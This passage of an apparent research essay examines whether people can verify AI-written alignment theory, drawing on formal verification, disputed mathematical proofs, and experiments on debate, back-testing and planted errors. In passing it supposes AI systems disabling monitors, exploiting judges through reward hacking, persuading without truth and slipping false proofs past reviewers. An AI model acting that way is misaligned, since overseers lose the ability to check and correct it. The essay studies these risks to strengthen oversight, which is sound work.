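In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. A theorem might show that honest argument is the best strategy once neither system can gain by changing its approach. Lean could verify the theorem completely, but that would not show whether training ever reaches such a state. Resolution acknowledges that a debate method is useless if training can't reach the safe outcomes.

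The theorem is still useful despite the gap, because it shows researchers which assumption to test. They can then run experiments to see how far real training departs from that assumption. Resolution also expects its proofs to concern toy models, so it calls for experiments even on results it has proved. But to decide whether to trust a much smarter successor, researchers would have to run those experiments on weaker systems.

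### Guarantees about the world

A more ambitious approach is to try to prove that an AI's actions will be safe in the world. David Dalrymple and others proposed it in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier has to establish that the AI meets the specification, or at least put a limit on the chance that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds related work in a programme called Safeguarded AI.

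Suppose an AI keeps a power grid at a steady frequency. Let x be the deviation from the target, scaled so that anything between −1 and 1 is safe. If the AI removes a tenth of the deviation every second in the world model, then each second x becomes 0.9x and x² shrinks by 19%. This proves that a grid that starts in the safe range stays there. In a complicated system, finding a quantity that always shrinks can be very hard, but checking one that an AI has found is much easier.

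Critics object that nobody can model the world accurately enough for such proofs to mean much. Suppose the model leaves out a push of 0.2 that the real grid receives every second. The deviation then climbs towards 2, twice the safe limit, because 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2. The proof is still correct about the model, but it doesn't apply to the real grid. The objection is stronger for AI systems that deal with people, whose behaviour nobody can describe in equations, and stronger still for an AI that looks for actions its designers didn't foresee.

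One reply is that a model can include uncertainty. If it allows for any push up to 0.1, the proof still works, because 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, calls for specifications that limit the probability of harm, and for models that can represent uncertainty even when nobody can assign it a probability. She also proposes monitoring the running system to check that observations still fit the model. On the grid, a monitor would detect the push of 0.2 within a second, while the deviation was at most 1.1, and could hand control to a backup. Monitoring protects against errors that show up gradually, but it helps much less if the first departure from the model is an AI disabling the monitor.

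The programme has become less ambitious about controlling advanced AI. In 2024 the plan was to build support for letting powerful AI act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its safety. By May 2026 ARIA had concluded that countries were unlikely to agree on this in time. It moved £18 million from training models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and made cybersecurity the first application. Formal proofs can do more in cybersecurity because a program's behaviour is easier to model than society.

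As proof search improves, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds ways for people to examine specifications, such as tools that point out hidden assumptions and awkward cases. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, hopes to develop definitions and safety methods together, as cryptographers have done. In cryptography, a new method sometimes reveals the right definition, and a proof that something is impossible can show that researchers asked for the wrong thing. AI systems could speed up both kinds of discovery. But while a power company can specify its safe range with two numbers, nobody yet has a comparable specification for an agent that accepts being shut down.

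## Disputed and uncheckable proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians have checked nearly all their theorems without a proof assistant. An author writes a proof, a few specialists read it, and the author explains or repairs any step they can't follow. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, recalls a case in which this worked well. Andrew Wiles submitted a proof in 1993 that contained an error, and he repaired it with his former student Richard Taylor before publishing some 129 pages in 1995.

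Checking a proof depends on agreement about what the terms mean and what counts as a proof. Researchers in agent foundations agree less about both than mathematicians do. The problems that have stopped mathematicians from checking proofs are likely to be worse in agent foundations, so the failures in mathematics are a useful test of premise 3.

### Too much to check

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74% (π/√18). In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. They reduced the infinitely many arrangements to about 5,000 candidates and used computers to rule out the rivals to the orange stacking, solving around 100,000 optimisation problems. The proof had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

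*Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to review Hales's proof. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify the computer calculations, and an editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The referees could follow the method, but there was too much to check. Checking every optimisation problem, at ten minutes each and 2,000 hours a year, would take one person more than eight years.

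The journal published the proof anyway, and Hales started a project called Flyspeck to have proof assistants check all of it. He and 21 colleagues finished in 2014. The theorem they proved says that for every packing V there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

$$|V \cap B(r)| \le \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

Here V is the set of centres of balls of radius 1, so any two points in V are at least 2 apart. The left side counts the centres inside a large ball B(r) of radius r. The large ball has r³ times the volume of a small one, so dividing both sides by r³ gives the share of space that the small balls fill. The last term becomes c/r, which goes to zero as r grows. A mathematician can read this statement in a few minutes and confirm that it is Kepler's conjecture. Once the proof assistants had accepted the rest, nobody needed to check the three gigabytes by hand.

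The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was even longer, and its weakness was harder to see. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, roughly as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in several hundred papers totaling more than 10,000 pages.

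Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete. One large case, the "quasithin" groups, depended on an unfinished, unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason. Specialists knew about the problem, but many other mathematicians used the theorem as if it were settled. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a two-volume proof totaling about 1,200 pages. In 2008, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller gap, a case that earlier authors had left out because of a wrong calculation about one of the 26 sporadic groups.

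Journals had refereed most of the papers one by one, but no referee was responsible for checking that together they covered every case. Developers would face the same problem with the safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe, which combine many pieces of research. A proof assistant would have exposed Mason's missing case at once, but it needs a formal statement of the final theorem, and nobody can write one for a safety assessment based partly on experiments.

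### Errors that a whole community accepted

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, a group of Italian geometers including Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi classified surfaces given by polynomial equations. Mathematicians still use their main results. But they reasoned largely by geometric intuition and relied on ideas that nobody had defined exactly, such as that of a "general" curve.

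Over time the school accepted false claims. In 1946 Severi published a proof that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones touching at their tips. Others later constructed surfaces with more, and the maximum is 65. In 1934 he had claimed that a fixed number of coordinates is enough to classify sets of points on any surface, up to a certain kind of equivalence. David Mumford proved in 1968 that this is false for a large class of surfaces.

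Reviewers inside the school could not catch such errors reliably because they shared the author's intuition, while outsiders could not tell which arguments were sound. Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, became convinced of the gaps while writing a careful survey of the school's results. He and André Weil, among others, then rebuilt the subject on algebra, with exact definitions of the ideas the Italians had used informally, and most of the old theorems survived. Zariski found the gaps partly because he had learned the subject from the people who made them, which is some support for keeping people at work on foundational theory.

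Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, worked in a field with exact definitions and still made errors that nobody noticed for years. In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about higher-dimensional shapes. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998, but he could not say which step of their proof was wrong. The mistake might therefore have been Simpson's, and Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until 2013.

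The other error, in a key lemma of a paper from the early 1990s, worried Voevodsky more. Several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work, but he found the error only around 2000, when he was lecturing on the paper and Pierre Deligne was checking every step. A weaker lemma turned out to be enough for the applications. He later explained that other mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it looks like arguments they know to be correct.

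The Simons Foundation describes a more general "trust bottleneck" in which mathematicians can't personally verify every result they need, so they rely on authors they know and journals they trust. AI systems with a long record of correct proofs will earn the same kind of trust. That trust may be less justified when the systems work on questions unlike those in their record. Because they learn from existing papers, their mistakes are also likely to resemble correct arguments.

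Voevodsky decided to check his own work with a proof assistant, and he designed a new foundation for mathematics to make this practical. Mathematicians constantly treat two objects as the same when the parts of one match the parts of the other. His univalence axiom makes this habit exact:

$$(A = B) \simeq (A \simeq B)$$

In words, the ways in which A can equal B correspond to the ways of matching A with B. For example, you can match heads and tails with 0 and 1 in two ways, so in this system the two sets are equal in two ways. A proof has to record which one it uses. Otherwise somebody could match heads with 0 in one step and with 1 in a later step, and end up swapping heads and tails. Mathematicians have disagreed for years about whether a similar confusion invalidates a famous proof in number theory.

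### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

Suppose a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let rad(abc) be the product of the different primes that divide them. For 3 + 125 = 128 these primes are 2, 3 and 5, so rad(abc) is 30, much less than 128. Such triples are unusual. The abc conjecture, from 1985, is that for every ε > 0 only finitely many triples satisfy

$$c > \mathrm{rad}(abc)^{1+\varepsilon}$$

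In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, released four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture using his "inter-universal Teichmüller theory". The papers were full of new terms and depended on a large body of his earlier work. Project LANA (2026), a group of just over ten mathematicians trying to check the theory in Lean, reports that in the first years people argued about whether anyone could verify the proof, as well as whether it was right. After seminars and workshops in Japan, China and Britain, many outside experts were still unsure which steps they needed to check.

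The strategy itself is easy to state. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, describes it in terms of a height h, which measures the size of the numbers involved. Raising numbers to the Nth power multiplies their height by N. If he can show that this hardly changes the height, apart from a small error C, then

$$Nh \le h + C \qquad \text{and so} \qquad h \le \frac{C}{N-1}$$

which limits the height, and the abc conjecture follows from a limit of this kind. The difficulty is that taking powers respects multiplication but not addition. For example, (1 + 1)² is 4, while 1² + 1² is 2. Mochizuki therefore keeps two separate copies of the number system, connects them only through structures that survive taking powers, and tries to reconstruct enough of the rest to compare heights.

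Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. They concluded that it fails in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and that no small change would save it. Their report arranges six of the quantities in a loop of copies of the real number line. One route around the loop multiplies by 1, and the other multiplies by

$$\frac{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + m^2}{m}$$

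which is about 4.7 when m is 3 and grows roughly like m²/3. Closing the loop would require an error as large as this factor. In the outline above, that is like weakening the inequality to Nh ≤ Nh + C, which is true of every h and limits nothing.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had merged copies that must stay separate in his theory. He agrees that their loop doesn't close, but says his proof doesn't use it. The two sides accept each other's arithmetic but disagree about what the proof's argument is.

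A journal run by Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021, which changed few minds. Mochizuki then released a 65-page answer to his critics. Peter Woit pointed out in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that the answer refers to Scholze and Stix only as "the redundant copies school". In 2023 Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw in the theory.

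In *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report*, Kirti Joshi (2024) says that many mathematicians accepted the report because neither Mochizuki nor his supporters could give satisfactory answers or examples. Joshi objects that people should reject a proof only after fully understanding its ideas. He also finds a gap in Mochizuki's work and has proposed a theory to fill it, which others have criticised. His standard would be dangerous for AI research assistants, because a developer who had to understand an AI's argument completely before rejecting it could end up relying on arguments that nobody understands.

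### Trying to put the theory into Lean

Lean had already worked well for another difficult proof, one of Scholze's own. He asked the Lean community to check it, and about a dozen mathematicians wrote the code, each taking the parts they knew best. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Scholze was always available online to answer their questions. The work took about a year and a half, according to the ZEN Mathematics Center, the Japanese institute behind Project LANA.

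Two of the people who led that work, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, are now core members of Project LANA. So is Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's who knows the theory well. The group began meeting for intensive workshops in February 2025 and soon got stuck on the disputed step. At first its members could not tell whether the problem was in the paper or in their own understanding. After a year of workshops they had narrowed it to one equation:

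$$\eta_q = \eta_S^{\mathrm{anab}} \quad \text{for some suitable } S$$

Each side of the equation is a map between two copies of the real number line, and the two maps are constructed differently. Project LANA believes that proving this equation would establish Corollary 3.12, and therefore the abc conjecture. Its July 2026 report says that the equation is "not manifestly false" but that the group has no proof, and it gives no verdict on the theory. The group also concludes that Scholze and Stix's loop doesn't by itself refute Mochizuki's strategy.

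The report also describes a problem with the term "linked", which Mochizuki's argument applies to certain objects. If it means only that some way of matching two of these objects exists, every pair of them is linked, so the property can't support any particular conclusion. Project LANA says the term needs a more precise definition before anyone can write it in Lean. A review of AI-written theory could easily find a similar problem.

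Mochizuki's group is also working on Lean code. He considers the logic of the disputed part simple and wants to use Lean mainly to communicate it to other mathematicians. In April 2026 he described the code as skeletal and placed it early in the first of five stages. According to Project LANA, it still contained many "black boxes", or parts that nobody had yet written out. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows if every black box works as described, but mathematicians disagree about whether one of them does.

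On December 7, 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture and several related results, working closely with Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that he had released only the statements, with a Lean placeholder where each proof belongs, and said the proofs would be out soon. If the proofs pass Lean's checks, mathematicians will know that the abc conjecture is true without knowing whether Mochizuki's argument works.

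Alpöge says the key was finding the right definition, after which everything was ready. This bears on premise 2, but it isn't yet clear how much of the definition came from Claude. People could also test the definition against conjectures they had already stated, which is rarely possible in agent foundations.

### The existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Their predictions are very successful but rely on approximations, and nobody had proved that an exact theory lies behind them. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* sets out the problem for the Millennium Prizes. A solution has to construct the theory in three dimensions of space and one of time, and prove that it has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

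On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof, checked in Lean, that the theory exists, though the mass gap was still open. OpenAI had given the material to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross and including Arthur Jaffe. The written version ran to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*), and the committee examined the Lean code first. It accepted the proof in November.

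Lean had already verified the proof. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee therefore compared the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and compared the Lean code with the written explanation.

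The standard axioms for a quantum field theory list properties that any such theory should have. A theory of particles that never interact satisfies them, and physicists have known how to construct one for decades. A formal theorem that some theory satisfies the axioms would therefore be easy to prove and would establish nothing about Yang–Mills theory. Jaffe and Witten ask for more, including agreement at very short distances with calculations that physicists already trust.

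OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the construction builds on. Lean doesn't record where an idea came from. Proper credit is fair to the people who did the earlier work, and it helps readers find a human explanation of the ideas and judge how much of the theory the AI system invented. Someone who overlooked the earlier work would overestimate what AI can do in a field where people haven't already done such work.

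The committee withheld the material while it worked, and many mathematicians objected. It defended a short, fixed delay because readers would then receive a result with an account of what it establishes. But it also decided that the group applying a policy shouldn't be the one to set it, and on November 25 it released everything it still had, marked as unassessed. By then other researchers had sent in several more submissions, and the committee could not promise to review each one. The experts had taken a month to assess one important theorem, and AI systems can produce hundreds of papers in that time.

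### Which cases resemble AI-written alignment theory

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. Specialists check most proofs without dispute, and even in these cases the main theorems usually survived. AI also removes the shortage of labour that delayed Flyspeck and the classification. Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, so an AI system that produced a proof like Hales's today could probably also formalize it within weeks. Formalization would prevent many ordinary slips, such as the sign error that Xena reports in three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which came with Lean code.

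The work of the Italian school is a closer match for agent foundations. Its members had strong intuitions, few exact definitions, and no independent standard for judging a new argument. A thousand copies of one AI model could agree with each other for a similar reason. But an AI system can search for counterexamples to its own claims, which often exposes a false theorem with little effort. For example, one sextic surface with 53 nodes would have refuted Severi's claim that 52 was the maximum.

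People fear that a superhuman AI theorist would produce something like Mochizuki's theory, a long argument in unfamiliar terms from an author whose answers don't satisfy the reviewers. An AI author would be easier to question in some ways, because it has no reputation to defend and people can ask it for a hundred worked examples or a version in different terms. They can also train it to explain itself clearly, but such training can reward explanations that merely persuade. An AI might also try to get a false proof accepted, which none of the mathematicians in these cases was doing.

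Yang–Mills theory is the best example in favor of leaving foundational work to AI. An AI system did the proof, and people repaired the statement in about a month because physicists had studied the theory for seventy years and knew what a false version of it would look like. Jaffe had helped write the description of the problem 25 years before he judged the answer. By contrast, a committee judging work on Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a smarter successor, would have to decide what to test for while it was reading the submission.

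Mistakes in mathematics also rarely hurt anyone. Mathematicians relied on an incomplete classification for 21 years before Aschbacher and Smith completed it. A developer who relied on an incomplete theory of trust might build a system that nobody could correct afterwards. The mathematicians also had as much time as they needed.

| Claim | Announced or published | Settled | Years | Main obstacle |
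|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2014 | 16 | Too many calculations |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 1983 | 2004 | 21 | An unfinished case |
| Severi's claim about points on surfaces | 1934 | 1968 | 34 | Inexact foundations |
| Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem | 1991 | 2013 | 22 | Nobody could locate the error |
| Mochizuki's proof | 2012 | Still disputed | 14 so far | No agreement on what the proof says |
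| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 2026 | 2026 | 0.1 | A formal statement that was too weak |

Only the last of these would fit into the two to nine months that Greenblatt allows for a leading company using its lead for safety work. At the speed mathematicians worked, none of the others would have fit even into the ten years he allows for strong international cooperation. AI could shorten the first two delays enormously. It would help less with a dispute like Mochizuki's. Project LANA needed a year of workshops just to find out which equation its members did not understand, and an AI system that already had the answer would still have to explain it to them at a pace they could follow.

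Mathematicians can also leave such a question open. Journals may publish a disputed proof, but nobody has to rely on it, and number theorists still treat the abc conjecture as unproved. A developer with a disputed proof of safety could likewise refuse to deploy the system. That is the right response to a proof nobody can check, but the longer the developer waits, the more it loses if a competitor is willing to go ahead.

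## Ways to judge theory that can be neither proved nor tested

The dispute over Mochizuki's papers is about a proof, so a proof checker like Lean could in principle settle it. Conceptual research has no equivalent check, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Premise 3 can hold for this research only if people find some other way to tell good work from bad.

Carlsmith points out that people can examine an output or the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you can study its claims, or look into its reviews and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because she doubts Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

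Researchers reviewing a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think she was trying to get it right. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they have to examine its output more thoroughly. Debate and decomposition are ways of using AI to help examine the output. Another method is to train an AI on checkable tasks and trust the skill to carry over, which relies on the process that produced the output. Researchers can use back-tests and planted errors to measure how well any of these methods works.

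### Debate before a judge

Debate, with two AI systems defending opposite answers before a judge, depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps non-experts judge claims. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a technology such as supersonic passenger aircraft, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it.

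The gain is real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups that gave confident members' votes more weight did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of the total. An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a gain of 6.9% on claims about COVID-19.

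These comparisons probably make debate look better than it is, because the lone adviser had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. In practice, you would ask a model for its best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no published test in which human judges did better with a more elaborate method than by consulting a leading model this way, and Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't provide one.

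AI judges benefited less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' tests without any planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. The researchers also had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of mixed models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A jury for AI-written theory should therefore not be made up of copies of one model.

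In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

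The second condition suggests where debate could help with foundational theory. If a critic points out that the Lean definition of resisting shutdown overlooks agents that copy themselves, a judge can confirm this in a minute, even if she would never have thought of it. But if the critic says that the definition "misses the point of trust", she has nothing to check.

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell when a judge had picked the wrong one. Nobody has an answer key for a new definition of trust. Debaters can also win with an argument so complicated that neither the judge nor the opponent can find the flaw. Training may make this worse, since debaters in one study learned to exploit their judge. However, Carro and colleagues say a different study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), gives the first evidence that training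 by debate makes models cheat less than a standard method does.

### Breaking a judgement into smaller ones

In decomposition, an AI splits a hard question into easier ones, people or other AI systems answer them, and somebody combines the answers. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. He imagines a huge team of average workers from an online marketplace trying to evaluate new research in string theory, and he doesn't think splitting up the task or having AIs debate would help them much. He expects less trouble when experts judge work at their own level, which is all that an alignment MVP requires.

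Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to splitting a question into parts. The first is that some of the parts will still be fuzzy. For example, a safety assessment might involve deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a more capable model is scheming, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say nobody knows how often this is true in alignment.

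The second objection is that people may not be able to put the parts back together. Suppose a definition of trust is adequate only if ten smaller claims are all true, and reviewers are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But in general

$$1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.50 \;\le\; P(\text{all ten true}) \;\le\; 0.95$$

If ten claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true ranges from 50%, if no two can fail at once, to 95%, if they can only fail together. Reviewers could assess each claim perfectly and still not know where in that range the chance falls. They would also have to be sure that no necessary claim was missing from the list.

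Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new papers that people could read carefully. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers, and the first would score well if the predictions were accurate. This would leave people with fewer connections to work out. But the first AI would score well for reproducing the original conclusions faithfully, so an error in the original research would carry over into the new papers.

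### Withholding a known result

Back-testing a method means trying it on a question that experts have already answered, to see whether it would have worked. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then testing whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach those results. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests with research projects completed after a model's training. Experiments so far have tested only the simpler ability of a model to produce the withheld result by itself.

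Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA. They counted a discovery only when a proposal exactly matched a result that was newer than the model's knowledge. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. The researchers also proved that such a model must produce falsehoods along with its discoveries. If γ is the average chance that one of its plausible new statements is true, then

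$$\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected falsehoods}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 20%, the model produces four plausible falsehoods for every discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues could pick out the discoveries by comparing the model's output with the known answers. Agent foundations has no such answers, so somebody would have to recognise the one good idea in five, which is what premise 3 is about. A back-test is therefore more useful if it also measures whether people can pick the withheld result out from plausible alternatives.

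A suitable result to withhold is hard to find. Current models were trained on text about logical induction, so they can't rediscover it. A newer idea would have the same problem as Clymer's test, because experts would not yet agree on its value.

One way around this is to train a model only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They ask whether such a model could arrive at later ideas like Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation, but don't report that talkie has. Given examples of computer programs, talkie could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. In its best result, it changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

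Old text is also hard to keep clean. Talkie learned about the New Deal and the United Nations from later writing that had slipped into its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 dated events to test whether a model can recall anything from after its cutoff. Scanning errors are another problem. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. Some simple cleaning raised that to 70%.

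The choice of questions can also give away part of the answer. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model trained on text from before 1900, then trained further to reason about observations that the physics of that time couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. Anyone choosing those observations today knows that they led to quantum theory. Researchers in agent foundations, like physicists in 1900, still have to work out which of many oddities matter.

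### Planting errors

A tester can insert a bad idea instead of withholding a good one, then count how many reviewers notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different systems.

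The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the researchers' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader should have asked whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results, but no system did. This is worrying for agent foundations, where the most serious fault in a definition may be a missing condition.

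Other tests gave lower figures. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best AI reviewer, which ran on a small model, caught 27% of the errors. It sometimes recorded an error in its notes and then left it out of the review. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert human reviewers also overlooked major errors and recommended publication. In *PRISM* (2026), which used real flaws, human reviews contained 31% of the critical flaws that reviewers had found between them, while the best AI system's reviews contained 64%.

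A high detection rate can mislead if the reviewer objects to everything. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the more successful systems generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. Some of the other comments were probably right, since the original papers had faults of their own, but an expert would have to check each one.

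Testers can plant whole useless theories as well as errors. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a standard test of whether a simplified model of a physical system can predict its own future. A model that represents every state as zero predicts that the next state will be zero, and is always right. This useless model passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second test, which checked whether the model preserved measurements chosen in advance, rejected it every time. Planting an empty definition in the same way would expose an AI safety test that accepts it.

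A test needs to do more than reject every planted fake. In another experiment in the same paper, a test of interpretations of a neural network's parts rejected all 16 fakes. But when the researchers removed parts whose interpretations had passed and measured the effect, they could confirm only 45% of those interpretations.

Planted errors are most informative when reviewers miss them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them it is faulty, because people who miss simple flaws are unlikely to find complicated ones. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might.

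### Trusting a skill to carry over

Developers could also train an AI on tasks that people can check and hope that it does equally good work on tasks they can't. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers only at the first two. Developers train the AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3.

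Bowkis and colleagues object that developers can never observe the step they care about, which is whether an AI's skill carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. Suppose developers want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, and they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't really measure honesty, the AI can become excellent at predicting them without learning what the developers wanted. To find out, the developers would have to judge its new experiments, and they chose this method because they couldn't do that. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, either a theory of how skills carry over that is good enough to make the check unnecessary, or a better way to judge the hard task, such as debate.

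For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected and rated 951 critiques of arguments in areas such as decision theory, ethics and AI safety. They can't say which moral theory is true, but they think experts can often agree on whether an objection to a particular argument works.

One argument in the collection tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This critique is mistaken, because the first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the moral claim is hidden in the second. Three raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1 for this reason, but Claude Opus 4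 gave it 0.9.

Most models still did better than chance at ranking critiques. Random guessing had an error score of 0.173, compared with 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model. Newer and larger models generally did better, which suggests that some general ability carries over. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

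The test used 2025 models, and current ones probably judge arguments better. The ratings also come largely from one person, Emery Cooper, so a model that disagrees with her isn't necessarily wrong. Even so, anyone who expects the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis to be skilled at philosophy too should want to see its results on a test like this one.

Developers could also judge the process by training an AI to imitate a trusted researcher, or by examining an AI's internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. Carlsmith thinks examining the internal workings would give strong evidence if the tools were good enough. It would show that the AI was trying to find a good definition, though an honest AI can still get the definition wrong.

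### A worked case in decision theory

Functional decision theory needs a definition of what would happen if a fixed procedure gave a different output, but it doesn't have one. Suppose an AI system proposes such a definition. The developer wants to know whether her reviewers can judge the proposal, with AI help if necessary.

A researcher could begin by testing whether an AI assistant can reproduce an older theoretical advance. Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and in 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished the causal and evidential ways of calculating expected value. Supporters of causal and evidential decision theory both accept this distinction, so experts can recognise it in the assistant's answer even if they disagree about how many boxes to take.

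The developer would train a model on text up to 1977, check that no later text had leaked in, and ask it many times why two sensible calculations give different advice in Nozick's problem. She would then rewrite the 1978 explanation in the model's style and mix it with nine of the model's failed attempts. People who had never studied decision theory would try to pick the best of the ten, some alone and some after reading a debate between copies of the model. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. If 12 of 40 people chose correctly alone and 24 of 40 chose correctly after a debate, she would have evidence that debate helps people recognise a conceptual advance.

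Getting the text would be difficult because works later than 1930 are still under copyright in the United States, which is why talkie stops there. One advance is also a very small sample. If the developer repeated the test with ten advances and people recognised seven, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, but decision theory may not have ten advances that everyone accepts.

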